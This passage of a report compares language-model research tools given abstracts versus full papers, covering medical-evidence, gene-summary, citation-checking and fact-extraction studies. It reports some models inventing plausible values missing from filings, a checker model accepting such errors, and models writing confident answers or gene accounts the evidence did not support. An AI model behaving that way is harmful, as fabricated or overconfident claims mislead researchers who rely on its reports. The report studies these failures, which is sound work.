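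The set-up also limited how much reading could help. The agent had five rounds for both searching and reading, so reading one paper left less time to look for others. Each read stopped at 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words, which covered around 41% of the body of a typical paper. A fairer test for a research assistant would use questions about facts in the body and let the agent read each paper to the end.

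### Answering medical questions

Once a tool has found the right papers, full text can make a weak model less accurate. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test of 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews, such as whether one treatment prevents more strokes than another. The model receives the studies the reviewers relied on and chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

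The researchers compared models given only abstracts with the same models given full text for every study that had an open copy and abstracts for the rest. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone, by as much as 24.8% for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model. The best models usually did better with full text. DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, gained 4.8%.

Length explains a good part of this. HuatuoGPT could take about 16,000 tokens at once, or perhaps two full papers, while DeepSeek R1 could take about 131,000. When the studies were longer than a model's limit, the software fed them in piece by piece and had the model revise its answer each time. Across the whole test, accuracy fell as the studies got longer, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

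HuatuoGPT also had trouble with the answer format. In the main test, it gave valid answers to fewer than 60% of the questions, and the researchers counted invalid answers as wrong. Some of its improvement on abstracts may therefore come from following the instructions more often rather than from understanding the studies better.

DeepSeek R1's gain probably underestimates how much full text helps a capable model. Only 114 of the 329 studies had full text, so the model got the same abstract in both conditions for the other 215. The researchers had also dropped questions that the available text couldn't answer, most often because the abstracts left out the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. A question about the migraine drug's effect on the liver would have been dropped if the trial was behind a paywall, even though full text matters for such questions.

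On the other hand, 4.8 percentage points is only about 14 of the 284 questions, and some of that could be chance.

Models didn't always use the full text when they had it. One question compared daily coronavirus testing in schools with ten days of self-isolation. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain, partly because test results were missing for many staff. The full paper was freely available, but DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model in the test, answered "no difference" and didn't mention the missing data. None of the 24 models got the question right. The models generally avoided the answer "uncertain effect".

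### Summarising what a gene does

A more recent experiment used stronger models and still found little benefit from full papers in the finished text. *Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026) describes a system that summarises what each human gene does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads abstracts and extracts findings backed by direct experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes a short account from those findings alone.

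The researchers repeated the reading step with full papers for a test group of 100 genes to see what they had been missing. They could get only about 46% of the cited papers. Across the 76 genes that had a substantial account in both versions, the number of findings rose 16.2%, from 925 to 1,075. The reading step used about 15 times as many tokens.

A separate model then compared the finished accounts. It rated the full-text version better for 20 genes, the abstract version better for 24, and the two tied for 33.

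Full papers gave the system about two extra findings per gene, on top of the roughly twelve it had from abstracts. The final account is short because Di Bernardo and Cheeseman matched its length to entries in UniProt, a standard protein database. In the main test it contained about five supported claims per gene. The most important discoveries about a gene tend to appear in abstracts, so the account probably had little room for the extra findings. A table listing every finding would have shown the gain.

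The judge may also have missed some improvements. It was an older model, and its instructions for other comparisons were to prefer the account better supported by the retrieved papers. If it had only abstracts to check against, a correct detail from a paper's body would have looked unsupported. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman don't specify which text it had for this comparison.

They conclude that abstracts are the right default for their purpose. That seems reasonable for a broad summary, though the cost argument is weaker than "15 times" suggests. Processing the whole genome from abstracts cost $2,505, most of it for writing rather than reading. If the cost of reading rose in proportion to the number of tokens, the full-text version would cost about $13,000, which is a lot for a free database but not for a drug company.

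Research on judging papers has had similar results. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) compares a model's rankings of 100 papers with those of human reviewers. The model agreed with the reviewers more when it had full papers, but the correlation was only about 0.04 to 0.10 higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that models gave health and life science papers higher quality scores when they had the full text. Other research hasn't found that those scores are more accurate. A model can evidently form much the same overall impression from an abstract as from the full paper, but that impression doesn't help someone who needs a specific detail, such as the number of patients who dropped out.

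### Asking for one particular fact

The largest comparison on a single item comes from *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), a study of how scientists use AI. The study used a small language model to identify the research methods in millions of abstracts. As a check, it applied a similar procedure to the methods sections of 347,522 *PLOS ONE* articles and compared the results with those from the same articles' abstracts.

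| Question | From abstracts | From methods sections |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text report any research method? | The two agreed for 94.5% of papers | The two agreed for 94.5% of papers |
| Did the researchers use an AI method? | Yes for 2.1% | Yes for 7.6% |

Nearly every abstract mentions some method, so which text the system read made little difference to its answers to the first question. The second question was whether a paper used AI, a detail that an abstract may well omit. If all the papers flagged from their methods sections really used AI, the system identified at most 27% of them from their abstracts.

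Nobody checked the full-text answers by hand, and Castro-Torres and colleagues warn that these answers probably include false positives. The gap varied by field. In the physical sciences and engineering, the figures were 5.0% from abstracts and 17.0% from methods sections. In medicine, they were 1.5% and 4.5%.

An abstract-only column headed "Used AI?" would contain a great many wrong noes.

Few experiments that compare abstracts with full text report scores for each field. *SciLitBench* (2026) reports them but doesn't vary how much of each paper the models are given. The best open models scored 0.97 for the year of publication and much lower for open-ended items such as what worked and what failed. In a harder task than copying facts, one model took 1,000 papers through a whole review. Of these, 33 reached the extraction step, and the model filled in every field correctly for only 4.

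### How sure the researchers sounded

Papers state some facts more confidently in the abstract than in the body, or the reverse. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly researchers stated their main result in different parts of a paper, across about 14,000 articles from eight MDPI journals.

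In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest, on average, in the discussion section. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences, the sections differed little. An assistant that has only abstracts could therefore present findings too confidently in fields such as healthcare, even if every sentence is faithful to the abstract. For example, "well tolerated" in the migraine abstract might become "generally well tolerated, although longer trials should monitor liver function" in the discussion.

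The model had the whole article each time and rated its sections separately, so it might rate an abstract differently if given only the abstract. Thelwall also used only one model, and didn't compare its ratings with human ones on the grounds that users receive the model's reading of the text.

### When the text doesn't settle the question

The most useful figures on guessing come from a system that checks citations. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) gave several models 565 claims, each with the abstract of a cited paper. The models had to decide whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't contain enough information to tell.

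| Model | Correctly answered "not enough information" | Correctly answered "supports" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 81% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "supports" in 34% of the cases where the right answer was "not enough information". GPT-5.4 was more cautious and called 33% of the supported claims unresolved. A research assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would therefore let through more unsupported statements, while one built on GPT-5.4 would leave out more true ones. The newer models weren't better than GPT-4 in every respect, so users can't assume that an upgrade will fix these errors.

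Sadeghi and colleagues then built a system that starts with the abstract and fetches the full paper only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim. It stopped at the abstract for 67% of claims. It scored 86.7, which was 4.5 points higher than the best abstract-only model. The final test had only 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four of them. The two stages also used different models, so the full text may not account for all of the gain.

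This would be a cheap way for a commercial tool to use full text where it matters most. But the method depends on the model detecting that the abstract isn't enough, and it might not fetch the paper if the abstract contains a phrase like "well tolerated".

Newer models are much better at holding back when the literature doesn't support an answer. *Affinage* included 20 genes whose retrieved literature didn't establish how they work, so the right response was to write nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an account for 19 of the 20, while Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 each did so for only one. *Affinage* also tested 18 genes with no papers at all, and the system declined every time.

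Declining to describe a gene with no useful evidence is probably easier than leaving one cell blank in an otherwise full row. The migraine abstract gives the model plenty of relevant text, and an invented dropout rate would fit naturally beside the 300 participants and the 1.8 days. None of these tests measures how often a current model would fill in that cell.

Language models may fill in details that are missing from the text they are given. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) describes models that supplied plausible values when a regulatory filing didn't contain the requested information. Every model scored zero on two items, average and peak annual water flow. A second model that was supposed to catch such errors tended to accept them. The study tested open models on filings rather than research papers, so it is weak evidence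 of how often a product such as Elicit makes this error.

### An illustration: exposed claims in a 50-paper report

The *Dictyostelium* figures allow a rough estimate of how many claims in a report might depend on text the tool didn't have. Suppose a report cites 50 papers and makes one claim from each. The tool reads 20 of the papers in full (40%, Elicit's average in April 2025) and has only abstracts for the other 30.

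In the *Dictyostelium* test, the abstract gave too little support in 350 of 1,642 pairs, or 21%. At that rate, the abstracts of 30 papers would give the tool too little support for about six claims. That number changes with the share of papers the tool reads in full.

| Share of papers read in full | Papers held only as abstracts | Exposed claims | Further claims with support only for the main point |
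|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 10 | 16 |
| 40% | 30 | 6 | 11 |
| 70% | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The calculation assumes that a report's claims are as detailed as the curators' notes, but they may be less detailed. Curators could choose any fact in the papers, while a tool with only an abstract will mostly write about what the abstract contains, which would lower the number. A table with columns for harms and dropouts would raise it, because the user has chosen the facts and abstracts often omit those two.

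It also assumes that paywalled papers are as likely as open ones to leave the fact out of the abstract, and that abstracts by biologists who study an amoeba are much like abstracts in the user's field. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the 21% is also based on labels from a language model.

An exposed claim can be true. A curator cited a real paper for every claim in the *Dictyostelium* test, and most are presumably correct. A tool could also get the fact from a review that cites the paper, or guess correctly. But a reader would need the full paper to check any of the six exposed claims.

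### From research systems to commercial products

Wang and colleagues' main finding probably carries over to any product that can search the full text of papers, but the size of the gain may not. Their collection had about 20,000 articles on one organism, while Elicit searches 138 million papers on all subjects. A paper that rises to first place among 20,000 might rank 200th in the larger index.

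The model that reranks the results also affects the ranking quality. With abstracts alone, Wang and colleagues got a ranking score of 0.61 from the model they later used in the full-text test and 0.71 from a larger one. A weaker model scored 0.54, which was worse than keyword search without reranking. Companies rarely disclose which model they use for reranking, so outsiders can't tell how well a product would use the extra passages.

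The losses that weak models showed on long papers in MedEvidence are the least likely to recur, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and current ones handle much longer text. Many products, including Ai2's tool, also give the model selected passages instead of whole papers. This avoids most of the length problem, but the selection can leave out the passage that matters.

*Affinage* used models from 2026, so it is a better guide to what current products can do. Its result applies best to short overviews of a topic, such as the summary at the top of a search page. It is a poor reason to accept abstracts in a systematic review, where the additional 16.2% of findings could be the ones the reviewers need.

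In a commercial product, a user who upgrades from a quick search to a deeper one may get more full papers, a stronger model and a longer list of sources all at once. The answer may well improve, but the user won't know how much of the improvement came from the full papers.
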